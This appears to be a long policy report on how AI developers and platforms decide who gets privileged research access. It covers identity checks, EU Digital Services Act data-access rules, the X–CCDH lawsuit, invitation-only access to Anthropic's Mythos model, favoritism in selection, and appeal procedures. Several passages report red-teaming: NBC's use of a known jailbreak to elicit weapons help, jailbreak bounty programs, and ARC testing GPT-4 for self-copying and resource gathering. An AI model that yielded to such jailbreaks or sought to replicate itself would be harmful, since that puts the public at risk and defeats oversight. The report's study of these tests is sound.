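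These reasons are stronger for a verification program than for an ordinary chatbot. A developer learns less from vetting if it can't tell a real Congolese document from a forgery, and it has less recourse after granting access if it can't take a user to a court that will act. It may also have to pay for local checks that only a few dozen researchers would use, which makes the risk of admitting the wrong person harder to justify.

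OpenAI's longer country list suggests that a developer can often screen individuals instead of excluding whole countries. OpenAI's contractor Persona checks new users against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. A developer could also publish a short reason for each country missing from its list, such as sanctions or the lack of a reliable document check. This would take little work, and governments would learn what to change. Some reasons might embarrass the country or help people evade a check, but "we cannot yet verify these documents" would do neither.

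### Credits, local vouching and the network of institutes

Lower prices are the easiest remedy to introduce. In August 2025, OpenAI launched a plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than a quarter of the price of its standard subscription, so it already adjusts prices to local incomes. Governments can also subsidize computing. By 2025, the IndiaAI Mission had gathered more than 38,000 processors and was offering them for an average of 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. This helps Indian researchers run models they can download, but it doesn't give them access to closed models.

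Local institutions could vouch for applicants whose documents a foreign contractor can't check. Universities in about 80 countries already use eduGAIN, a network of academic login systems, to confirm to outside websites that a person works for them. A developer could accept that confirmation along with a video call. However, eduGAIN has thin coverage in much of Africa, and a corrupt or politically controlled university could vouch for the wrong people. No major verification program seems to have tried this approach on a large scale.

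The international network of AI safety institutes has a longer record. Kenya was the only African country among its ten founding members in 2024, and none were from Latin America. In a joint exercise led by Singapore and Japan, members tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. They found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and that they needed people who spoke the languages to check the automated grading. But anyone could download the two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so the exercise didn't give researchers access to anything restricted. The network also works through governments, and the Congo wasn't a founding member.

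### Open-weight models as a substitute

Munga (2026) reports in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that many African developers have turned to open-weight models. Anyone can download, change and run these models on their own machines, usually without a subscription and with no risk of being cut off. The largest family on Hugging Face is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than 150,000 derivatives, followed by Google's models with 83,000.

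These developers are not necessarily favoring Chinese models. Sunflower, a model for Ugandan languages, is built on China's Qwen 3, but its developer used Google's Gemma for newer work. Munga explains that the smaller Gemma models need less computing power, fit on phones and handle speech, which helps where many people can't read. RUSI cites Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa as signs that countries may rely more on their own or open models if access to closed ones narrows.

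For some research, an open-weight model is better than privileged access. The lecturer in Kinshasa could study its internals, retrain it on Lingala and publish her results without asking anyone's permission. She would still need a computer powerful enough to run it, though. A 2024 survey by Zindi, an African data-science platform, found that only about 5% of the continent's AI practitioners had the computing power they needed.

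She also couldn't use an open-weight model to find out how Claude or GPT-6 behaves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a tracker of AI agents' behavior found large differences between models, with open-weight ones faring worst. If her open-weight agent leaked a customer's account details, a closed one still might not, and that difference would matter to a bank in Kinshasa choosing between them.

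An open-weight model may be good enough for a researcher in the Global South who studies malicious apps, but RUSI judged in June that closed models still had an advantage in the most difficult reasoning about how to exploit software. The thieves behind those apps can download the same open-weight models as she can. Denying her access to closed models protects the public only if the same restriction also keeps out attackers who need the extra ability, and it leaves her defending local users with weaker tools than her colleagues in Boston.

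## Civil-society organizations and journalists as applicants

Newsrooms and campaign groups also investigate how AI models treat the public, but most access programs are designed for scientists and security professionals. A digital-rights charity may employ skilled data analysts but have no laboratory, ethics board or journal articles to list on an application.

### Deadlines, campaigns and sources

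A newsroom covering an election can't wait months for a decision, as a university researcher often can. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide on an application for a platform's internal data, and can take longer if it gives notice (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025). Journalists also choose when to publish, but a developer usually wants time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it.

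Some applicants are openly in conflict with the company. A charity may ask for access to a model while lobbying for a law to restrict it. The *New York Times* has been suing OpenAI for copyright infringement since December 2023, and OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products to produce evidence. Other publishers license their articles to OpenAI, which gives them a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

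Journalists also have to protect their sources. A reporter who wants to check a leaked account of a chatbot's behavior may have to type parts of the leak into the chatbot, and a developer that retains users' data could then identify the leaker. In August 2025, Reuters reported that internal Meta guidelines had allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. An access form that asked for the source of that document would have conflicted with the reporter's duty to protect the source.

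### What outsiders have found

Civil-society organizations and journalists have done important work with ordinary access. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists scored about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and serious sourcing problems in 31%. The broadcasters had an interest in the result because they compete with these assistants for audiences, but others can ask the same questions and check the scoring.

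In the same month, NBC News tested the safeguards on OpenAI's models. Its reporters used a known jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, to ask for help with explosives and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. GPT-5-mini complied in 49% of tests and two open-weight models complied in 97%, while the full GPT-5 refused all 20 requests. NBC reported the weakness to OpenAI and didn't publish the prompt, much as a security researcher would have.

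The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, studied images made by Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Grok had posted about 4.6 million images over 11 days around the new year of 2026. From a random sample of 20,000 of them, CCDH estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure for children is extrapolated from only about 100 images in the sample. CCDH couldn't see the users' prompts or the original photographs, so it couldn't determine how many of the people shown had consented.

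Ordinary access was enough to find all these problems, but not to answer some of the questions they raised. For example, NBC could measure how often a jailbreak worked, but only OpenAI had the records needed to determine how many people were using it.

### Public data under Article 40(12)

CCDH's study involved two kinds of data that the Digital Services Act treats differently. The images were public, so they fall under Article 40(12), which requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data on their sites. The article expressly includes researchers at non-profit bodies, organizations and associations. Users' private prompts would be internal data, which a platform has to share only with vetted researchers.

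| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Internal data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles the application | The platform | A national regulator |
| Affiliation with a research organization | Not required | Required |
| Independence from commercial interests | Required | Required |
| Disclosure of the research funding | Required | Required |
| Data protection and a need for the data | Required | Required |
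| Free publication of results | Not required | Required |

A campaign group can qualify for public data without becoming a research organization. To get internal data, it would have to meet the EU's definition of one, and a group that mainly campaigns probably doesn't.

Article 40(12) doesn't mention journalists. A reporter at a non-profit outlet could plausibly present an investigation as research into systemic risks in the EU, which is the only use the article allows. A reporter at a commercial newspaper would have more trouble showing independence from commercial interests, especially if the paper earns money from the platform.

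The public-data route has a weakness because it lets platforms screen the people who want to scrutinize them. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) includes 27 people who had applied to platforms' existing access programs. Two received all the data they asked for, 16 part of it and nine none. The regulator found its respondents through research networks and asked them to pass the survey on, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

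### How X screened applicants

The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over researchers' access to public data. Two years later it fined the company €120 million, the first penalty under the Digital Services Act. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to the failures over data access.

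Before 2023, Twitter (now X) gave thousands of academics free access to up to 10 million posts a month. X ended that program. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) reports that X admitted only 12 researchers between late August 2023 and early May 2024, with a standard limit of 1 million posts a month. Anyone could buy the same access for $5,000 a month. Three employees reviewed the applications alongside other duties, and X gave no sign that they knew much about research on systemic risks.

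X asked applicants about their organization's mission, board members, shareholders and grant recipients, and about "indirect" sources of funding. It argued that its form followed the legal conditions. Its internal guidance advised particular scrutiny of non-academic groups because many have commercial interests. The European Commission replied that the law doesn't justify requiring all this information, and that X asked academics the same questions anyway. Two researchers feared that X was using the form to find out who funds the whole field.

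X's narrow reading of the law also caused problems for other applicants. X asked two researchers for extensive further information, then rejected them because they worked outside the EU. Strict screening can also change the research of applicants who are accepted. One successful applicant deliberately proposed a narrow study of election misinformation that would be "impossible for X to reject", and X still asked three times for confirmation that the study wouldn't cover misinformation more broadly.

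In its final decision, the Commission found that platforms can't deny researchers access to public data for lacking an affiliation or working outside the EU. It also objected to X's fees and its ban on scraping (collecting web pages automatically). Marsh and Seiling explain that qualified researchers may scrape public data without asking first, though a platform may block them until they show that they qualify. They add that X blocked a request for data on non-consensual sexualized content from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems. Marsh works there and so has an interest in the dispute, but the Commission's evidence supports the general complaint.

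X has promised free access, faster screening and new terms that don't forbid eligible researchers to scrape, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit, but the Commission accepted it on July 16 after clarifying several points.

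X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

### What AI developers offer

No comparable law requires AI developers to give campaign groups access, so eligibility depends on each program. A non-profit campaign group that does research can apply to OpenAI for research credits or, if it has a scientific project, to Anthropic's AI for Science program. It usually wouldn't qualify for either company's subsidized seats for academics. A newsroom's security staff could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access to analyze malware sent to its reporters, but this wouldn't help the reporters investigate Claude.

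Both companies also sell discounted subscriptions to non-profits, and OpenAI and Microsoft have funded AI projects in local newsrooms through the Lenfest Institute, a journalism foundation. This support helps organizations use AI in their own work but doesn't give them relaxed safeguards, internal records or earlier versions of a model to compare.

No major developer appears to run a program that gives journalists testing access beyond press previews. A preview lets a reporter try a product shortly before its release, usually under an embargo, and the company chooses who gets one. Journalists with the right expertise could apply to be outside testers. OpenAI invited specialists from many fields to apply in 2023. But such testers may have to sign confidentiality agreements, which reporters would find hard to accept if they want to publish the results.

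### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

A group that gets its data without permission may face a lawsuit. In 2023, CCDH published reports accusing X of profiting from hateful accounts and failing to remove hateful posts. X sued that July and accused the group of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*).

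X's legal claims concerned how CCDH got its data. X said CCDH had broken X's terms of service by scraping posts. It also said the group had used a login belonging to another non-profit, the European Climate Foundation, to reach X data held by Brandwatch, a company that analyzes social media. X called this a breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. X sought millions of dollars for lost advertising.

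Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on March 25, 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X had lost the advertisers because of what CCDH published, not because CCDH scraped the posts. X could have sued for defamation, but it would then have had to prove that the reports were false. Breyer also found that X hadn't shown the kind of technical loss that the hacking law requires. He applied a California law that lets courts quickly throw out suits aimed at public debate.

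A federal judge dismissed X Corp.'s lawsuit against nonprofit researchers, as the Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil-liberties groups had urged. The groups argued that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to recover damages for harm to their reputation (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*).

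X appealed, arguing that its complaint was about unlawful access to data, and that CCDH was an activist organization that wasn't gathering news and had manipulated the data to hurt X's business, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. Breyer had pointed out that X brought a similar suit against Media Matters, another non-profit that had criticized it. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that at a hearing in 2026, one appeal judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

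In December 2025, the US State Department announced visa bans on CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. Ahmed, who lives legally in the United States, sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. In Coimisiún na Meán's survey, which came before the bans, 43% of respondents listed legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying platforms as a possible barrier to applying.

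X's one reasonable complaint was that CCDH had allegedly borrowed a login, which would have bypassed the only check on who could see the data. Any access program would have reason to forbid borrowed logins. But X could have asked for the login to be closed without seeking damages for the reports.

### Should an applicant's views count?

The argument for ignoring an applicant's views is that they are weak evidence of whether the research is sound or the data will be safe. A campaign group with a random sample, published scoring rules and a secure server may do better work than a neutral professor with none of these. Critics are also more likely to look for faults the developer would prefer to leave alone. If a developer is allowed to reject its opponents, readers can't tell whether favorable findings reflect a good model or friendly researchers.

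Developers can argue that confidential material is more valuable to a campaign than to a scientist. A group could read 1,000 internal safety tests, find 20 dangerous answers and release the worst three on the day of a parliamentary vote. The answers would be genuine, but the public wouldn't learn that the failure rate was 2%. The group could also pass trade secrets to lawyers suing the developer. Customers whose conversations appear in the records never agreed to have them used in a campaign.

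No campaign group seems to have misused privileged access to an AI model to quote results selectively or help a litigant, but few have had such access. The risk is serious enough to justify restrictions on confidential data, but it is a poor reason to reject applicants for being critics. Academics could misuse access in the same ways, and companies can be selective when they publish their own test results.

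Questions about funding are harder to settle. A developer has good reason to ask whether a competitor is paying for a study, but a non-profit that a developer has subpoenaed may not want to share its full list of donors. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticized it, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was backing them. Some of the groups denied this and called the subpoenas intimidation.

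### Terms both sides could accept

Suppose a children's charity that campaigns for stricter AI laws asks a chatbot's developer for a sample of conversations, so it can study how the chatbot responds to teenagers who mention self-harm. A workable rule would require the charity to state its question, how it will draw the sample and how it will score the answers before it sees any data. To make selective quotation easy to spot, the charity would have to publish the total number of conversations along with any examples. It would also have to disclose who is paying for the study and who will handle the data, but not its other donors or campaigns.

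Someone other than the developer should decide whether to approve an application. In comments on the EU's rules, CDT Europe, a digital-rights group, proposed limiting platforms' comments on an application to matters such as privacy, security and whether the data exists. The applicant could then reply or change the request. CDT Europe also proposed a faster track for urgent subjects such as an approaching election, which would suit newsrooms.

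CDT Europe would open the most sensitive data only to researchers who can show that they would protect it to a correspondingly high standard. A charity might have to work in a secure environment and take away only its results. It could then campaign freely with its published findings, but could not give the underlying conversations to its lobbyists or lawyers.

The developer would get a short, fixed period before publication to correct errors and flag anything that identifies a customer. It could ask for a longer delay, also with a fixed limit, if the report described a way past the safeguards that the developer hadn't yet repaired. It couldn't veto the report or sue over business lost because of accurate findings. If the charity broke the data rules, it would lose access and pay for any harm the breach itself caused.

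Newsrooms would need two changes. CDT Europe wanted researchers who receive public data to promise not to share it with anyone else, which would be unworkable for reporters because their editors, lawyers and fact-checkers need to see the evidence. The rule could let these people see the data under the same duties of confidentiality. Reporters would also need the developer to promise not to search their prompts to identify a source, and an outside auditor to check that the developer complies.

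The hardest term to agree on would be the one covering a journalist who finds evidence of a crime or a concealed danger in the confidential records. A developer would want the journalist to remain bound by the confidentiality agreement, but few editors would promise in advance to keep such a story secret. An independent reviewer could quickly decide whether the public interest justified disclosure, though a newsroom might still publish without waiting for the decision.

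## Early access, invitations and accusations of favoritism

Charities and newsrooms can at least see the application forms that put them at a disadvantage. Some of the most restricted models have had no application form, and the developer instead invited the users it chose, often starting with business partners or people its staff knew.

### Why developers invite people

A developer can invite companies it already works with faster than it can run an open call, which needs published rules and staff to read applications. Many partners had used Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June, so a slow selection process would have shortened the defenders' head start.

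Choosing testers by invitation also lets a developer keep information secret. Rivals would learn from a public call for testers that a new model exists and roughly when it will appear. If the model finds flaws in widely used software, the developer has to trust the testers not to reveal those flaws before someone fixes them.

Developers also prefer people whose competence they have seen. A company that maintains an operating system can fix the flaws a model finds in it, whereas an outside researcher has to report them and wait. A developer can learn from a former colleague's recommendation that someone works carefully, which is hard to learn from an application form. But people outside these circles may never be considered, however good they are, and they receive no rejection to challenge.

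### Early access before 2026

In 2022, Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck experimented with GPT-4 months before its release. Their employer had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. In March 2023 they published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete artificial general intelligence. OpenAI had trained the model further before releasing it, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments on the same version. The researchers also described their approach as somewhat subjective. Readers had to take more on trust than usual, though Microsoft's stake in OpenAI doesn't make the findings wrong.

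OpenAI also gave former colleagues early access to GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. Its founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, as had Beth Barnes, who led the testing. Few people had their experience with such models, so OpenAI might well have chosen them even without the personal ties.

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for risks in GPT-4. They typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and strong academic or industry backgrounds. In the document it published about the model's risks, OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts probably influenced which risks they looked for and how they interpreted them. Testers with similar backgrounds can therefore miss problems even if none of them wants to please the developer.

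OpenAI's December 2024 call for safety testers accepted open applications and supplemented its existing testing. But the application period lasted only about three weeks, including Christmas, which favored people who could write a proposal quickly.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to let selected organizations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. The company named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organizations without naming them, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

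Anthropic's published criteria only described the organizations it had chosen. It said the unnamed organizations "build or maintain critical software infrastructure" and that the partners' systems make up a large part of what attackers could target. Anthropic didn't say how it measured importance or how many organizations met the standard but were left out. Open-source maintainers could ask for access through a separate program, so the selection wasn't entirely by invitation.

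At least four of the 11 named partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia), or their parent companies, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Any sensible list would include Amazon and Microsoft, even if that looks like favoritism, because a flaw in Amazon's cloud or in Windows could affect a large share of the world's computers. The business ties are more troubling for organizations near the cutoff, which were harder to choose on merit, and Anthropic didn't name those organizations.

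### Who objected

Banks and their regulators were among the first to complain. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named as having access, though Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs soon told investors that they had it too. Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026) report in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* that some banks without access questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European bank that had the model.

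Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have access to Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, which had been left out, disagreed. He said that everyone wanted access but that it was right to limit it for now.

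Partners initially worked under a nondisclosure agreement, which made the advantage larger. A big bank could learn of a flaw in software that a small bank also used and be unable to warn it. In mid-May, Anthropic allowed partners to share their findings with regulators, other companies and the public, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. On the same day, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, released a letter demanding this change, but Anthropic had already begun telling its partners about it. Sharing findings helps outsiders with flaws in software they have in common with partners, but it doesn't help a small bank find flaws in programs that only it uses.

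Open-source developers had a different complaint. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a data-transfer tool built into a huge range of software, was not part of the project. According to Liverton Security, which sells security products, he thought the first group left out many projects the internet depends on. Anthropic kept most of the list secret, so outsiders couldn't check how many were missing.

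### From about 50 organizations to open applications

The White House opposed Anthropic's first attempt to widen the group, which would have added about 70 organizations for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites concerns about security and a shortage of computing power. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "[c]ompute is not a constraint" and that its talks with the government were collaborative.

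In June, after several weeks of working with the government, Anthropic announced about 150 new organizations for Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as water and healthcare. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was due to become the first EU body with access.

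Anthropic also gave a clearer criterion this time. It said that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people affected is a reasonable way to rank companies whose software millions of others use, but Anthropic made the estimates itself and didn't explain the exceptions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic again declined to name the new participants.

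Organizations had spent the previous two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Lobbying favors companies that already have an Anthropic account manager or an office in Washington. Invitations continued after the expansion. For example, PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had invited Fifth Third, an American regional bank.

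In August, Anthropic began offering the model's results to more people without giving them direct access. Customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code, list flaws and suggest repairs, but they couldn't tell it to write an attack. The choice of partners then mattered less, because companies that weren't partners could buy much of the defensive benefit.

When Anthropic opened Mythos models to applicants on October 6, it said existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, the highest tier of its Cyber Verification Program. New applicants for that tier face an in-depth review, so organizations Anthropic picked in April kept an advantage after applications replaced invitations.

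By June, the first partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Palo Alto Networks, which usually discloses fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, disclosed 26 in one day in May. These results show that Anthropic chose capable organizations, but nobody knows what the others would have found with the same access.

### OpenAI's sign-up and its limits

OpenAI used the dispute to present itself as the more open company. In April, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to Trusted Access for Cyber once they passed its checks. Fouad Matin, a researcher there, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The company also criticized restricting advanced models to "a very small group of approved partners", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*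 (2026). A source told Axios that even government agencies went through the same vetting as companies (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*).

But OpenAI also restricted its most permissive models, which were invitation-only when the program began. In April, it released GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. On May 7, it released GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure, and said the ordinary model with relaxed safeguards was enough for most teams. The two companies therefore differed more over access for the average defender than over access to their riskiest models.

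The two developers also chose many of the same organizations. In April, OpenAI named 17 participants in its program. Five were also named as Glasswing partners. Four more were banks that had access to Mythos Preview, according to their chief executives or to people who spoke to Sims and colleagues. The overlap suggests that size and reputation counted for more than friendship with one developer. Companies that were already powerful still gained an advantage, because they got new tools from both developers before their smaller competitors did.

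### The charge that companies favor friendly researchers

Security companies want access so they can protect their own systems. Researchers who study the developer's models also worry that the developer will choose people who are unlikely to embarrass it. Shayne Longpre and colleagues made this argument in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* in March 2024, writing that companies' access programs represent too little of the research community, provide too little funding and lack independence from corporate interests.

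Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for all researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. A company would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend their accounts for doing research (a technical safe harbor). Outside bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't limit these protections to researchers it favors. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

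Companies adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its existing promise of legal protection for security researchers to cover academic research on model safety. In August 2024, Anthropic started paying outsiders to find jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous subjects. The program was initially invitation-only, though people could apply for an invitation. Both companies still decided who got early or privileged access.

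In 2025, many of the same people published a follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard reports of AI flaws, broad disclosure programs with legal protection, and a center that would pass each report to every affected developer. These measures would help critics who find problems in public models, but would do little for those who want to test a model before its release, when the developer still has to choose a small group of testers.

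The 2024 paper showed that company-run programs create an opportunity for favoritism. To show that a company actually favors its friends, researchers would need data on how it treats similar applicants.

### How to detect favoritism

A higher success rate for applicants with personal ties isn't enough, because they may also be better qualified. Suppose 200 people apply for early access, and 40 of them have worked with the developer's staff:

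| | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants admitted | 18 of 30 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Weaker applicants admitted | 1 of 10 (10%) | 11 of 110 (10%) |
| All applicants admitted | 19 of 40 (48%) | 41 of 160 (26%) |

Applicants with ties succeed almost twice as often overall, but the developer treats applicants of equal strength the same. If it had admitted 27 of the 30 strong applicants with ties, favoritism would be a more likely explanation.

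In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold studied 114 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. They had to go to court to get the reviewers' scores. They measured merit mainly by how much each applicant had published and in which journals. Among applicants of the same sex with similar records, those with a tie to a committee member received higher scores for competence, by about as much as three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science* would have added. Men also scored higher than women with similar records.

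Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on later applications to the council's successor and published the results in 2008. They found that the bias against women had disappeared and that women scored about 10% higher than comparable men, but applicants tied to a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15%. Both studies measured merit by publications, so part of the advantage could reflect strengths that only people who knew the applicant could see.

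Natalia Zinovyeva and Manuel Bagues (2015) avoided much of this difficulty by studying academic promotions in Spain, where a lottery assigned evaluators to committees. Two equally good candidates could therefore differ only in whether the lottery had picked someone they knew. Candidates whose committee included a supervisor, co-author or colleague were about 50% more likely to succeed.

Ties can also improve decisions. Danielle Li (2017) studied reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health and found that they were biased in favor of work related to their own, but also better at judging it. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. A developer that ignored everything its staff knew about applicants might choose worse testers.

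Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of access to AI models. Outsiders would need to know who applied, how strong their applications were, whom they knew and what the developer decided, and developers don't publish this information. Invitations are harder to study because there are no rejected applicants to compare with the people invited. A researcher would have to build a comparison group, for instance by ranking open-source projects by how many other programs depend on them. The researcher could then check whether projects with ties to Anthropic received Mythos Preview ahead of equally important projects without them. This would require the full list of recipients.

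### Possible remedies

Publishing criteria is the easiest remedy. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, "on what published criteria" and with what recourse for those left out. Precise criteria make favoritism easier to spot. For example, anyone can check whether a firm is credited in the public register of software flaws, but not whether the firm is "critical". Precise criteria are less useful for a new kind of model, when the developer doesn't yet know which skills its testers will need.

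Developers could also name the recipients. OpenAI named some of its participants and the first four recipients of its cybersecurity grants, so outsiders can look for a pattern. Anthropic had a reason to keep its public list short, since attackers who wanted Mythos could use it to choose whom to hack. It could have immediately published the number of recipients by country, industry and size, and released names later. An independent auditor would also need the rejected applications, under a duty of confidentiality, because the published names would cover only successful applicants.

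Recusing staff who have ties to an applicant would help less than it seems. The Swedish council barred committee members from scoring applicants they had ties to, but those applicants kept their advantage because the other members gave them higher scores. A developer could reduce this effect by hiding the tie from the people who decide. Li's findings suggest letting the person with the tie submit facts about the applicant's work, but not vote.

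Having an outside body choose who gets access would address the developer's own interests more directly. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body from the public and private sectors might eventually take over work like Glasswing. OpenAI's George Osborne has also said that AI labs shouldn't be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety", according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. But an outside body would need to learn about secret models early, and its members might also favor their friends and employers. Governments have their own preferences, so letting them choose could lead to a different kind of favoritism.

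For urgent cases, a developer could invite a first group for a fixed period and commit in advance to opening applications when it ends. Anthropic opened Mythos models to applicants six months after the launch of Glasswing. An announced deadline of 90 days would have kept the early start for the most important software and given everyone else a date to prepare for. However, Anthropic would have had to finish its safeguards sooner or postpone the opening.

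## Refusal, revocation and appeal

Any screening process will turn away some people who qualify. It will also lead to some mistaken revocations, which withdraw access that a researcher already has and can stop a project halfway. A fair procedure for correcting these mistakes has five parts:

1. Notice: the researcher learns of the decision, if possible before it takes effect.
2. Reasons: the researcher learns why, in enough detail to respond.
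3. A chance to answer: the researcher can correct the facts or add evidence.
4. An independent second look: someone who didn't make the decision reviews it and has the power to change it.
5. A time limit: each step has a deadline.

The law usually requires public bodies to provide much of this. Private companies can mostly choose their customers, so researchers in a developer's program depend on that developer's terms.

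### What developers' terms provide

If an applicant to OpenAI's Daybreak program fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks, override the result or grant access. Some applicants get another attempt, which seems to be an improvement on the summer, when a support worker told one applicant that the program didn't allow "retries or appeals". In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that applicant writes that OpenAI's contractor had accepted their identity documents and that Anthropic had approved them instantly.

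Applicants in several threads quote the same error message, which doesn't distinguish between a failed identity check and an ineligible account. They can't tell from it whether retaking a blurry photo would help or only waste an attempt. The message also refers them to support, which can't change the result.

OpenAI gives clearer reasons when it revokes access because of a member's plan or security settings, since the notice names the requirement the member no longer meets. However, one user reports in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that after a July 7 notice cited a lapsed subscription, they resubscribed and submitted the same documents as before, but verification kept failing.

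Anthropic emails applicants a decision or a request for more information, so some can respond before they are refused. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence. Reapplying is a quick way to supply a missing certificate, but it is less useful to applicants whose evidence was good enough the first time, because nobody has to reconsider the original decision.

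Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This condition gives Anthropic no obvious right to remove a member merely for criticizing the company. But Anthropic decides whether a violation has occurred, and the clause does not require it to give members notice, reasons or a chance to respond.

Both companies have separate appeal routes for people they ban from their products altogether. OpenAI includes an appeal link in its deactivation email and has a form for people who can't open the email. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* directs banned users to a form they can reach only by logging in to the banned account.

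| Decision | Reasons | What the user can do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: failed Daybreak verification | No details of the checks | Try again, if the page allows it | None stated |
| OpenAI: deactivated account | General categories, such as policy violations or a security concern | Appeal by link or form | None stated |
| Anthropic: refused by the cyber program | None promised | Reapply after seven days | Targets for new applications to the two lower tiers |
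| Anthropic: banned account | General categories, such as repeated policy violations | Appeal to the Safeguards team | None stated |

A user banned for suspected abuse can appeal formally, but a researcher who fails an identity check may have no formal appeal. The usual justification is that a ban takes away something the user already had. A researcher who loses Daybreak access also loses something they already had, so this doesn't explain why they should have to apply again as a newcomer.

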